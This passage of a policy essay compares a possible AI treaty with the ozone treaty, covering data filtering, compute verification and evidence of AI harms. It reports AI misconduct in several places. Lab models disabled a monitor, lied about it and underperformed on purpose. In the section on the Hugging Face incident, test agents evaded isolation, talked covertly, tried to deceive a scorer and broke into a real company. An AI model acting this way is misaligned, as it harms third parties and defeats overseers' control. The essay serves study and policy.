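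The filtered models did poorly on questions about the removed material and showed no measurable loss on unrelated tasks. The team then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on up to 300 million pieces of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted for as many as 10,000 training steps, while earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, had usually failed within a few dozen. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the computation required. The resistance to retraining matters most for open-weight models, since anyone who downloads one can strip out a safeguard added at the end.

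The experiment has two limits. First, each model took about 2.3 × 10²² operations to train, by the rule of six operations per weight per piece of text. That is about 1,600 times fewer than the 400-billion-weight model in the earlier example, and a much more capable model might work out the missing facts from ordinary biology. Second, the filtered models could still use the dangerous information when someone supplied it with the question, for instance through a search tool.

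Most customers would accept this substitute because they have no use for instructions on making a pathogen more deadly. Vaccine researchers might lose useful information, though a developer could offer them an unfiltered model under supervision. A government with a secret weapons programme would not accept the substitute, and could supply the missing documents itself. Filtering is therefore promising against small groups but weak against states. It also works only for knowledge contained in recognisable documents. Nobody could filter out the ability to plan or write software without ruining the model, and those abilities matter most for loss of control.

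### Provable guarantees

Engineers can already prove mathematically that some small programs never break certain rules. Finke describes a 2023 proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro to extend this to AI. Developers would train a network, then extract the algorithm it had learned using interpretability, the study of how networks work internally. They would write the safety requirement in mathematical form and attach a proof that the algorithm meets it. A computer could check the proof before running the system. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so users would not have to trust the developer.

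Extracting a model's algorithm and proving that it meets a safety requirement would, if it worked, be the best substitute for buyers who want safety. The proof would cover all of the model's behaviour, while tests cover only a sample. But nobody can yet extract a complete algorithm from a large language model. The requirement must also be defined exactly, because a proof covers only what the requirement specifies. A programmer can do this for "never send data to this address", but "never help anyone build a weapon" is harder to define because it depends on who is asking, what they already know and what they do next.

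Finke notes that many people in the industry, openly or not, treat provably safe AI as out of reach. Provable safety may come sooner for limited parts of a system, such as the software that controls access to a laboratory machine. But a state that wanted a forbidden capability would write a requirement that permitted it.

### The same power, made safe

AI companies usually hope for a model that is just as capable but reliably does what its developers intend. Research towards this goal is called alignment. Such a model would in one respect be better than any CFC substitute, because customers would give up nothing and the same companies could sell it.

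There is no accepted way to show that alignment has succeeded. One approach is to list all the concepts, or "features", that a network uses and check that they explain its answers. Finke reports that most interpretability researchers take this approach, but that nobody has made it into a precise standard. Another approach is to attack the model. In a test that Finke describes, well-rewarded testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers out of a protected model. Nobody succeeded on all ten test questions, although testers often succeeded on some. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

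That test concerned misuse. Loss of control is harder to test for because models can sometimes detect that they are being tested. Even if developers prevented loss of control by making a model perfectly obedient, it would also obey a dictator or a criminal, so anyone who wanted the dangerous capability would want that model.

| Candidate | Does most of the job | Bearable cost | Danger removed | Today's developers could profit |
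|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow systems | For well-defined tasks | Often | Most loss of control | Partly |
| Scientist AI | For research and advice, if it works | Unknown | Loss of control, unless someone builds an agent from it | They would lose sales of agents |
| Filtered models | Yes, outside the filtered subjects | Yes, at small scale | Some misuse | Yes |
| Provable guarantees | Unknown | Unknown | Whatever the requirement covers | Yes, if it works |
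| Aligned models of equal power | Yes | Unknown | Loss of control, if it works | Yes |

### Could a rule create the missing substitute?

The case against any substitute for general capability is that the same abilities make a system both valuable and dangerous, so developers can't remove the danger without removing what customers pay for. A system that can do most of a scientist's work can do it for a weapons programme, and one that can run a company unsupervised can also pursue aims its owner never chose.

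The value and danger of CFCs also came from the same property. Their stability made them safe to keep in a kitchen, but it also allowed them to reach the ozone layer. Chemists still found molecules that were stable enough for a refrigerator but not for a long journey through the atmosphere. A shared origin therefore doesn't prove that value and danger are inseparable. However, the separation worked for CFCs because customers wanted cooling and did not care how long the gas survived outdoors, whereas many AI customers want the general ability itself.

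People who expect regulation to produce substitutes can cite Dugoua's results. AI companies have little reason to develop a weaker but safer product while a stronger one is legal, just as DuPont had little reason to develop a coolant at several times the price. Dugoua thinks the ozone treaty succeeded through a series of modest but binding steps, each of which pushed companies to innovate and so made the next step cheaper. An AI agreement might begin by requiring filters for biological-weapons knowledge and become stricter as the methods improved. Large customers could help, as the carmakers did, by promising in advance to buy only models that meet the standard.

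The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the chemists of 1987 had a short list of molecules and could measure whether each one was toxic, cooled well and spared the ozone layer. AI researchers have no agreed way to measure whether most of their ideas work. Companies respond to a rule by doing whatever satisfies it, and Finke expects AI companies to work hard to meet the conditions for lifting a limit, whatever those conditions are meant to achieve. If the test is poor, that effort would produce models that pass it without necessarily being safer.

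The effect of a rule also depends on what it makes scarce. Dugoua draws on an old idea in economics, that when something becomes expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. Limits on CFCs led people to use fewer of them, which protected the ozone layer, but a compute cap would lead developers to get the same capability from less compute, which would not reduce the danger. It could even speed up the efficiency gains that make the cap less effective. To encourage safer designs, an agreement would have to reward safety directly, for example by allowing larger training runs for developers who could show that their systems met a demanding standard. That exemption would require a safety test that nobody yet has.

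The case for induced substitutes would be stronger if developers repeated the filtering experiment on a frontier model and found that it stayed useful to biologists but could not reconstruct what it had missed. It would also be stronger if a version of Scientist AI matched ordinary models on real research, or if a regional law that rewarded safer designs produced a rise in working products like the rise in patents that Dugoua found. The case would be weaker if capable models routinely recovered filtered knowledge, if simple software turned every non-agentic system into a competitive agent, or if customers kept paying much more for the abilities that worry safety researchers.

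The substitute condition could now be met for some specific dangers. For example, filtering out biological-weapons knowledge has experimental support, costs little and suits existing companies. The condition is not met for a general limit on advanced AI, because the substitutes that work are only partial, and nobody has shown that those that might be full substitutes are safe.

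## Testing whether violations could be seen

As long as AI has no good substitute, every member of an agreement would have a reason to cheat and would want a way to catch others cheating. Under the ozone treaty, states report their own figures, but scientists also measure CFCs in the air, creating a record that no government can later change. CFCs last for decades and spread around the globe, so an air sample from a remote island can reveal production that a government left out of its report.

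### How the air exposed illegal CFC-11

States had to end production of CFC-11 by 2010, and the production they reported had been close to zero since 2006. Old foam and cooling equipment still leaked the gas, but emissions should have fallen as that stock ran down. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) found that emissions had increased instead.

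Their method depends on knowing how fast the atmosphere destroys the gas. CFC-11 has an average lifetime of about 57.5 years, so if emissions stopped, its concentration would fall by about 1/57.5, or 1.7 percent, a year. From 2002 to 2012 it fell by only 0.85 percent a year, because emissions of about 54,000 tonnes a year were replacing part of what the atmosphere destroyed. After 2012 it fell about half as fast. The team calculated that annual emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes (plus or minus 5,000), or 25 percent.

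A slower fall did not prove that anyone was making CFC-11, because changes in the upper atmosphere could have slowed its destruction. The team's simulations suggested that this might explain as much as half of the apparent increase in emissions. But the gap in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also widened, and no simulation with constant emissions reproduced that. Leaks from old products were an unlikely cause because the leak rate would have had to double in 15 years. Measurements at Mauna Loa in Hawaii suggested that the extra CFC-11 came from eastern Asia. After 2012, the autumn air that carried other industrial gases from there began to carry more CFC-11 too.

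Using measurements from two monitoring stations in eastern Asia and wind records, scientists traced much of the extra CFC-11 to the Chinese provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Manufacturers make CFC-11 from carbon tetrachloride and usually produce some CFC-12 along with it. Eastern China's emissions of these two chemicals rose and fell on a similar schedule to its CFC-11 emissions. *More to offer from the Montreal protocol* (2024) credits the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, with tracing the gas to illegal production and use by China's foam industry.

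China inspected factories in late 2018 and 2019 and announced tougher enforcement. NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature* (2021), from the American agency that runs one of the two global measurement networks, gives emissions before, during and after the violation:

| Period | Global CFC-11 emissions, tonnes a year | From eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56,000 | 7,200 |
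| 2014–2017 (global figure to 2018) | 70,000 | 15,000 |
| 2019 | 52,000 | 5,000 |

CFC-11 emissions began rising more than five years before the announcement in May 2018, but they were back to their old level within about a year and a half of the announcement. The delay did limited damage. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021) estimate in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* that the unreported production will add less than 2.5 percent to the chlorine in the atmosphere, provided it does not resume.

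The case also shows how much the treaty depended on the air measurements. The Chinese inspections found far less CFC-11 production than the measurements implied. At least 40 to 60 percent of the rise came from eastern China, but nobody has located the source of the rest because large parts of the world have no monitoring station nearby.

A similar puzzle remains unsolved for HFC-23, a strong greenhouse gas that factories produce as a by-product of making HCFC-22. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025) puts the gap between reported emissions and those inferred from atmospheric measurements at 9,600 to 13,300 tonnes. The treaty's experts could not identify a source large enough to explain it, and some delegates wondered why they kept asking for updated reports. UNEP's *Issues for discussion* (August 2026) lists ten regions and locations where new stations could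 fill gaps in coverage, and work is under way to assess the suitability of five. Where there are no stations nearby, measurements can prove that some reported figures are wrong without showing who reported them.

### The traces that AI development leaves

An AI agreement could not work if violations took five years to detect. CFC producers had to keep producing for years to do much harm, whereas a training run may last three months, after which its owner can copy the model elsewhere. Members would need to detect a forbidden run before it finished, and preferably before it began.

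Inspectors of AI development would also have no equivalent of the atmospheric samples that can reveal violations of the Montreal Protocol. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) contrasts them with nuclear inspectors, who can measure how enriched a sample of uranium is. It argues that inspectors in a data centre would find no physical trace that separates a permitted computation from a prohibited one. Outsiders therefore have to look for the equipment, energy and people that a training run needs.

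| Signal | What it reveals | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and location | How much computing an owner could do | What the owner runs, and whether the chips have moved |
| Buildings | Large new data centres, often long before they open | Which chips are inside, and any small cluster in an ordinary building |
| Power | Roughly how many chips could be running | Whether they are training a model, serving users or doing work unrelated to AI |
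| Heat | Whether a large site is operating | The same as for power, since nearly all the electricity ends up as heat |
| Network equipment | Whether many chips could work together on one run | Whether they are doing so |
| Staff | What a project is for | Whatever they do not know or are afraid to say |

Outsiders can measure few signs of a violation on their own. Satellites can photograph buildings, power lines and cooling plants, and detect the heat of a large site. Chip records come from sellers and customs officers. Information about network equipment comes from purchase records or from someone who has been inside. Staff can provide information only if they choose to talk or their government lets foreign inspectors interview them.

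### How visible a training run would be

The power that a run needs gives a rough idea of how easily outsiders could spot it. Suppose a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is close to an H100, and does useful work at 40 percent of that speed. In an hour it performs

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3,600 = 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations

A run of 10²⁵ operations then takes about 7 million chip-hours, so finishing it in 90 days (2,160 hours) would take about 3,200 chips. If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the cluster draws about 4.5 megawatts. The other rows in the table below scale in proportion, and the last column compares each run's power draw with the 29.6 gigawatts that Stanford's AI Index gives for all the world's AI data centres.

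| Training run (operations) | Chips needed for 90 days | Power | Share of world AI data-centre capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 160,000 | 225 megawatts | 1 part in 130 |
| 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts | 1 part in 6,600 |
| 10²⁴ | 320 | 0.45 megawatts | 1 part in 66,000 |
| 10²² | 3 | 4.5 kilowatts | 1 part in 6.6 million |

A cluster of 160,000 chips needs about as much electricity as a small gas-fired power station produces. Its construction, grid connection and cooling equipment would be very hard to hide. At 10²⁴ operations, where both draft treaties set their ban, the load is closer to that of a large supermarket. At 10²² operations, where Scher and colleagues would require inspectors' approval, it is less than that of many home chargers for electric cars. These figures will tend to fall, because newer chips do more work for the same energy and a developer willing to wait longer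 needs fewer of them.

The illegal CFC-11 emissions were conspicuous partly because other emissions were low. They added a quarter to what old equipment was already leaking. A cluster of 320 chips would be hidden among the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, nearly all doing legal work, and make up less than 0.002 percent of the total.

Tightening an AI limit makes this worse, whereas new CFC emissions looked more suspicious as the ozone parties came closer to ending production. If states kept lowering an AI cap to offset better algorithms, the smallest forbidden run would shrink from 320 chips to about 3 in a little over four years. By then the members might have to worry about ordinary computers as well. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, covers only specialised AI chips and leaves open whether consumer graphics cards could also be used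 to break the rules.

Counting chips can help where measuring power cannot, but current counts are poor. The gap between the high and low ends of Epoch's estimate of chips smuggled into China is about eight times the number of chips needed for the largest run in the table. If 160,000 missing chips were gathered in one place, their power use would probably reveal them. The same chips divided into groups of 320 could support hundreds of forbidden runs at 10²⁴ operations, none of which would stand out.

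### Telling training from ordinary use

A cluster that everyone can see may still be legal. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models, so the same cluster could lawfully run them for millions of users. Inspectors would have to distinguish training from inference (running a finished model). Both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and inspectors could not reliably tell them apart with a power meter or a heat camera.

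Training and inference differ in how much data the chips inside a data centre exchange. Training keeps changing the model's weights, and the chips have to share those changes constantly. During inference the weights stay fixed, and chips that serve different users exchange much less data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Scher and Thiergart, discusses limiting the speed of the connections between groups of chips, which would leave enough capacity for inference but too little for large-scale training.

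The distinction between training and inference is becoming less clear, though. When developers train a model further on tasks they can score, much of the computing goes into producing the model's attempts, which is inference. Training methods that need less communication would also weaken a rule about connection speeds. A check that works on today's methods may therefore need frequent revision, and most of the people who know best how to revise it work for the companies being inspected.

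### What inspectors could use now

Scher and colleagues divide the first task, finding the chips, into two parts. Governments would track each new chip from the factory, which is feasible because so few companies make them. To find chips already sold, governments would combine sales records, mandatory reporting, power monitoring, intelligence work, whistleblowers and challenge inspections (visits to a suspected site at another member's request). New chips would be much easier to track, and the smuggling estimates suggest that a search for those already sold would miss many.

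A registry also has to establish that the chips stay where their owners say they are. In one method, a trusted computer sends a message that only a particular chip can answer and times the reply. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond through optical fibre, so if the round trip over an ordinary fibre link takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most about 1,000 kilometres away. This could show that a chip had left the country it was sold to, but not which building it was in or what it was doing.

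Some checks are already available. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates on-site inspection as established but invasive. It describes video inspections and live video tours directed by an auditor as "relatively established" and somewhat less invasive. The least invasive check is an independent audit of whether exporters have investigated their customers, but that reveals who bought the chips and little about how the buyers use them. All these methods detect violations but do not by themselves stop them.

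*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also classes physical inspection as "currently deployable" and points to its long record in nuclear agreements. It adds that inspections take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. An inspector who visits a data centre once a quarter could miss most of a 90-day training run. The strictest kind of audit it describes would add short-notice visits, laboratory tests that destroy sample chips, and constant monitoring for deception. It cites Brundage and colleagues' view that such audits are "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

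Several groups want devices to do the continuous monitoring. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes "workload certificates", signed records that a chip's security hardware would help produce. The operator would declare whether each job was training or inference and where in memory the weights and data were. Software on the machine would then check that the job met the agreement's requirements. The operator might still hide a certificate or run a job without creating one, and a secretly modified chip could send data without recording it. Inspectors would therefore need other evidence that the set of certificates was complete.

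*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes collecting some of the evidence outside the chips. A separate device on a cluster's network connections would record the traffic, so that inspectors could later check it against the operator's account of the work. Inspectors would then not have to trust the processors, which a rival may control. The design is still schematic.

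*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* discusses the more ambitious idea of attaching programmable hardware to each chip to block prohibited computations. This would prevent violations as well as reveal them. The paper suggests that the American government could use a defence contract to have Nvidia work on the design, so the hardware is still far from something a treaty could require.

Scher and colleagues accept that such devices are not ready. Their agreement would start by giving inspectors continuing physical access to the chips, and would move to tamper-resistant hardware as it became available. They believe this would be "technically sufficient if implemented today", though they expect advances in AI to make it less effective. The claim is plausible for large declared sites, where inspectors would be present all the time, but less so for small undeclared ones. The plan limits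 unmonitored groups to 16 H100s, which would draw only about 22 kilowatts, so finding a slightly larger group would depend almost entirely on sales records and informants.

Scher and Thiergart also warn that a highly capable AI might help its owner defeat the checks. They list mechanisms that need research well before anyone can use them. If a government waited for a crisis before funding that research, its inspectors would have little equipment.

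### What an inspection would give away

Chemists can measure CFC-11 in air sampled in Hawaii without the consent of the country under suspicion, and without learning anything about a factory's customers or a government's plans. AI inspections would reveal far more. Someone with enough access to tell what a chip is computing might also be able to learn how a company trains its models, copy the weights or read users' private questions. Some data centres are also used for military or intelligence work, which the great powers are especially unwilling to open to inspection.

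Workload certificates partly address this. If the machine's own software checks the job, an inspector in principle needs to see only the result of that check. But both sides then have to trust the software and the hardware beneath it. A Chinese official might reasonably suspect that a device designed in California contained a backdoor, and an American official would suspect the same of one designed in Shenzhen. Hardware that can refuse forbidden computations is especially worrying, because whoever controlled its rules might be able to shut down a rival's permitted computing during a war.

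The technical studies mostly do not address these objections. *How to Catch a GPU* explicitly does not assess legal, commercial or sovereignty frictions, so its favourable ratings mean that a method could work if states allowed it. The ozone treaty did not have to overcome such objections to get its most reliable evidence.

By the tests used for the other conditions, the requirement that violations produce physical signals is met only for the largest runs, and only in the sense that outsiders can see that a suitable cluster exists. The requirement could be met for checking what a large, declared cluster is doing, since inspectors can already visit data centres and lack only permission to stay. It is not met for a cap of 10²⁴ operations or lower, because the agreement would then depend on knowing where nearly every AI chip is, and governments have already lost track of several hundred thousand.

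Two developments would improve that verdict. One is a registry that tracks chips from the factory onwards and runs until the older, untracked ones have worn out or become obsolete. The other is a public trial in which skilled attackers with full control of a cluster fail to train a model without a monitoring device detecting it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests starting with American export controls, which already give the government a reason to check where chips are. That would test the location methods under real conditions, but it would not show that either China or the United States would accept the same checks on its own data centres.

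## Judging how settled the evidence of harm is

Governments would be more willing to let inspectors into their data centres if they agreed on what the inspections were meant to prevent. The ozone negotiators agreed in 1987 on the harm they wanted to prevent, although they had much less proof of it than people tend to remember. For AI, the level of agreement depends heavily on the harm in question.

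### What scientists knew in September 1987

Governments were working together on ozone well before anyone reported the hole. In 1977, as IISD recounts, they adopted a World Plan of Action for joint research. When they signed the Protocol ten years later, two of the main claims about CFCs were still open:

| Claim | Standing at the signing | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| CFCs carry chlorine into the stratosphere, where it destroys ozone | Widely accepted | Confirmed |
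| Less ozone means more ultraviolet light and more skin cancer | Widely accepted, with uncertain numbers | Confirmed |
| The ozone layer had already thinned over populated regions | Measurements did not show it | Shown in March 1988 |
| CFCs caused the Antarctic hole | One of several explanations | Strong evidence within weeks, and an expert panel's backing in March 1988 |

Researchers had three rival explanations for the hole. Susan Solomon and others proposed that chlorine from CFCs reacted on ice clouds that form in the extreme cold above Antarctica. Others thought that winds were lifting ozone-poor air from below, or that solar activity had increased the nitrogen compounds that destroy ozone. The aircraft expedition under way during the final talks found that ozone fell where a reactive form of chlorine rose, which supported Solomon's explanation. Its scientists announced their first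 results about two weeks after the signing.

So the negotiators signed without proof, but they had a joint assessment and a single, measurable harm. Ground stations had been recording the thickness of the ozone layer for decades. Governments disagreed about how much ozone the world would lose, but they would have accepted the same readings as evidence of who was right. The theory also linked the harm to the chemicals the treaty controlled, by predicting roughly how much ozone a given tonnage of CFCs would destroy.

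### A shared assessment for AI

The nearest equivalent for AI is a review that governments commissioned at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. More than 100 experts contributed to its second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which covers evidence published before December 2025. The EU, the OECD, the UN and 29 countries nominated advisers. The report's list of those countries includes China but not the United States, although many contributors work there. By contrast, American agencies helped to organise the ozone assessment.

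Some of the contributors disagree sharply about how dangerous AI is. Sayash Kapoor, who was in the writing group, and Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser, are computer scientists at Princeton. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI is a tool people can keep under control, much as they did electricity. It is encouraging that people with such different views could work on one account of the evidence. But that account treats each harm separately, and some have far more evidence than others.

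### Cyberattacks

The evidence is strongest for cyberattacks, because criminals and state-backed groups already use AI in them. In November 2025 one AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models for 80 to 90 percent of the work in an intrusion, with people making only the critical decisions. In a competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, an AI system found 77 percent of the flaws the organisers had planted in real software.

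It is less clear how much worse AI has made things overall. Bengio and colleagues note that a rise in recorded attacks may partly reflect better detection, and that defenders can use the same tools to find and fix flaws first. They are unsure whether attackers or defenders will gain more. Narayanan and Kapoor think defenders tend to have the advantage because they can search their own systems before an attacker does. As with the disagreements about ozone, better evidence could settle much of this one, in particular better records of attacks and repairs.

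### Biological weapons

For biological weapons, nearly all the evidence comes from tests. In one study, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a weapon, though this did not establish that the models could.

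The most direct evidence would come from an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without AI. Researchers cannot lawfully ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use harmless tasks that need similar skills. Earlier studies found little or no effect, but a recent one found that AI helped substantially. Small samples may explain part of the difference. Suppose 2 of 20 novices succeed using only the internet and 5 of 20 succeed with AI. The success rate is 2.5 times as high with AI, but that gap could easily arise by chance. If the figures were 10 and 25 out of 100, the gap would be unlikely to arise by chance.

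Some experts think the equipment, the restricted materials and the practical difficulty of the work would still stop most novices. Narayanan and Kapoor add that instructions are already online, so bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, and that governments should control the materials. Their argument works well if AI only repeats what a search engine would find, but it is weaker if AI can tell a beginner why an experiment failed, which is closer to what the virology test measured.

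### Loss of control

Loss of control, in the safety report's sense, means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that people could regain control only at extreme cost, if at all. For this to happen, systems would need the ability to evade oversight, a tendency to use that ability, and an opportunity to do so. In laboratory tests, a model told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated monitoring system and then made false statements about what it had done. Models have also scored lower than usual on ability tests when told that a high score would lead to restrictions.

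Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that existing systems were not capable enough to cause a loss of control, since they lost track of long tasks and often could not recover from errors. Experts disagree about whether future systems could. Some think AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time, while others take even the possibility of human extinction seriously.

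Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system does enormous harm that nobody intended, a "speculative" risk. They mean that the true risk might be zero and that research could help to establish whether it is, not simply that the risk is small. They put it in the same category as an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it was not, and further measurements settled the matter. No measurement could settle an estimate that nuclear war has a 10 percent chance of happening within a decade, because that depends on future events.

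Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the risk because organisations usually trust a system with important work only after it has done well at less important work. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible broke traffic laws on the way, its owner would shut it down long before putting it in charge of a factory. This is a good argument about clumsy systems, but it is less convincing about a system that recognises tests and behaves well only during them. They regard such deception as an engineering problem that AI will help to solve. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to their essay, disputes several of its main claims, including that people can manage the risk by controlling AI systems without first making sure that the systems' goals are safe.

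### Extinction

The claim that AI could cause human extinction is much stronger than the claim that it could cause a catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses "catastrophic" for harms that affect roughly a tenth of the world's population but still allow recovery, and "existential" for harms from which humanity could never recover. Nobody can observe an existential harm and then learn from it, so the evidence for existential risk consists of arguments, smaller failures and people's estimates.

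Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 percent, according to Common Dreams. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that senior employees at AI companies are generally more worried than junior ones. People who work at these companies may know things that outsiders do not, but people who worry about extinction may also be more likely to take jobs in AI safety.

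In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. One group gave a median probability of 5 percent that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Another group gave a median of 10 percent that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. Loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause that outcome, so the second probability should not be higher than the first. The survey shows that many researchers take the danger seriously, but the figures are too sensitive to wording to use as measurements of the risk.

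Narayanan and Kapoor go further, arguing that nobody has a sound basis for such probabilities. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules, but neither method is available for AI catastrophe. That is a fair reason not to use a survey's 5 percent in a cost-benefit calculation. But it is no reason to assume the probability is zero, and governments still have to decide what to do without a reliable number.

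People who agree about the evidence might still disagree about a general limit. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restricting powerful AI to a few organisations would concentrate power, make more people depend on the same vulnerable systems and exclude most researchers from safety work, all of which could make a catastrophe more likely. The ozone negotiators did not face this problem, because nobody argued that phasing out CFCs would destroy more ozone.

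### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Two detailed accounts came out on 26 August. OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), with a longer technical report. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

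On 8 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on 898 tasks to measure how well its models could break into software. The agents had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products, and some ran on an unreleased research model. The tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may have been impossible. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but they could all reach a shared service that supplied software packages. Some found ways to use it to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet.

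About 1,200 agents used this improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They soon worked out how to produce the answers without solving the tasks. But in their written reasoning they assumed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained each answer, so they looked for ways to deceive it. On 10 July one agent found Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the internet. By the next day agents were running their own commands on the company's servers, and about 700 eventually took part in the attack.

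Some agents acknowledged in their reasoning that they were doing something wrong. One wrote "This is arguably unauthorized" but then went back to pursuing its goal. Others ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks but would give the rest of the group useful information. The attack was pointless because OpenAI's scorer did not check how the agents had found their answers.

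OpenAI did not stop the attack on Hugging Face. Activity against Hugging Face dropped on 12 July, when many of the agents' runs had ended and the attack had produced little of use. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, the day agents gained control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters, and OpenAI connected the activity to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July. A team at OpenAI had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the managers who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant this was.

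The accounts differ slightly on the agents' motive. OpenAI says a primary motive was to cheat by looking up solutions, whereas Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Neither account suggests that the agents set out to damage Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, an employee there, similarly said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026).

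### Whether AI has had its ozone hole

The incident settles whether AI agents can carry out a complete cyberattack in the real world without a person directing them. In February, five months earlier, the safety report stated that nobody had reported an AI system carrying out a complete real-world attack. The incident also weakens the objection that AI systems undermine controls only in contrived laboratory scenarios, since these agents broke through real controls and reached a real victim.

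The incident provides much less evidence about catastrophe. The agents were trying to pass a test, and OpenAI says they obtained only limited private data from Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the guardrails on the company's public products would have detected the activity as unsafe. That may be true, but the outside investigators did not check the report. They also had only six days on site, and OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their remit did not include how the behaviour arose in training.

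Anthropic's Dario Amodei thinks a more capable swarm with similar faults could have done catastrophic damage. He worries that within six to twelve months one might be able to take over the whole internet, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. He knows the technology well, but he is extrapolating from one event. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote before the incident, but a reader who shares their view could say that the incident went as they would expect. A faulty system failed during testing, other people's security limited the damage, and the developer is now fixing the fault. The two readings differ mainly on whether failures will stay small enough to learn from as the systems improve. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents.

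In some ways the incident resembles the ozone hole as it looked in 1985, a striking event whose wider meaning experts disputed. The incident was not the only sign of trouble. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

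But the ozone hole was an instance of the harm people feared. The Hugging Face attack was at most an early sign of a much larger harm, and OpenAI itself calls it a "warning shot". Nobody knows how to estimate the probability of a large failure from the number of small ones. Other scientists could also confirm the hole with their own instruments, whereas the records of this attack belong to the companies involved. An American or Chinese official could accept every fact in both accounts and still conclude only that companies should test their models more carefully.

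### What a common measure would look like

Laboratories in different countries can check a chemical's ozone-depleting potential. A measure of AI danger would need to give similar results no matter who applied it and to track a harm that governments care about. It would also help if governments accepted the method before they knew how their own companies would score.

No single number could cover all four harms. For biological weapons, the measure could be the increase in novices' success at an agreed harmless task, with enough volunteers to rule out chance. For cyberattacks, Narayanan and Kapoor suggest tracking the balance between attackers and defenders instead of attackers' abilities alone. For loss of control, a panel could count serious unauthorised actions and weight them by severity, much as the treaty weights chemicals:

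rate = sum over incidents of severity weight ÷ hours that agents worked

Suppose a faked test result counts as 1 and a break-in at an outside company as 100. A developer with 20 faked results in a million agent-hours would score 20 per million hours, and one with a single break-in would score 100. Nobody can yet calculate such a score from METR's 44 cases, because the total hours have not been published. The weights would be harder to agree on than ozone-depleting potentials, which come from chemistry. A developer that searched its records carefully would also find more incidents and get a worse score than a careless rival, so outsiders would have to count the incidents.

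METR wants outside experts to have enough access to run the models involved and analyse their training data. The Hugging Face inquiry shows that this could work at least in part. OpenAI gave the investigators more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and Wijk and colleagues say the company removed nothing important to their conclusions without telling readers. But OpenAI had agreed to the inquiry and set its limits. An international panel would need the same access to every leading developer, including those in China and those that would rather refuse.

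Neither existing international body has shown that it can get this access. The safety report reviews published research and makes no policy recommendations. A separate UN scientific panel, which grew out of a 2024 General Assembly agreement, has the task of setting out what is known and unknown about AI, according to Common Dreams. The ozone parties have three expert panels, which cover the science, the environmental effects, and the technology and its costs. A similar division would let AI scientists agree on how often agents escape their controls without having to agree on whether to ban those agents.

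Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that experts will reach a consensus on AI risk, because the two camps differ in their values and in what they count as good evidence. But they want both camps to design research together, and they support incident reporting and whistleblower protection. So even the people who disagree most about extinction could agree to collect the same data.

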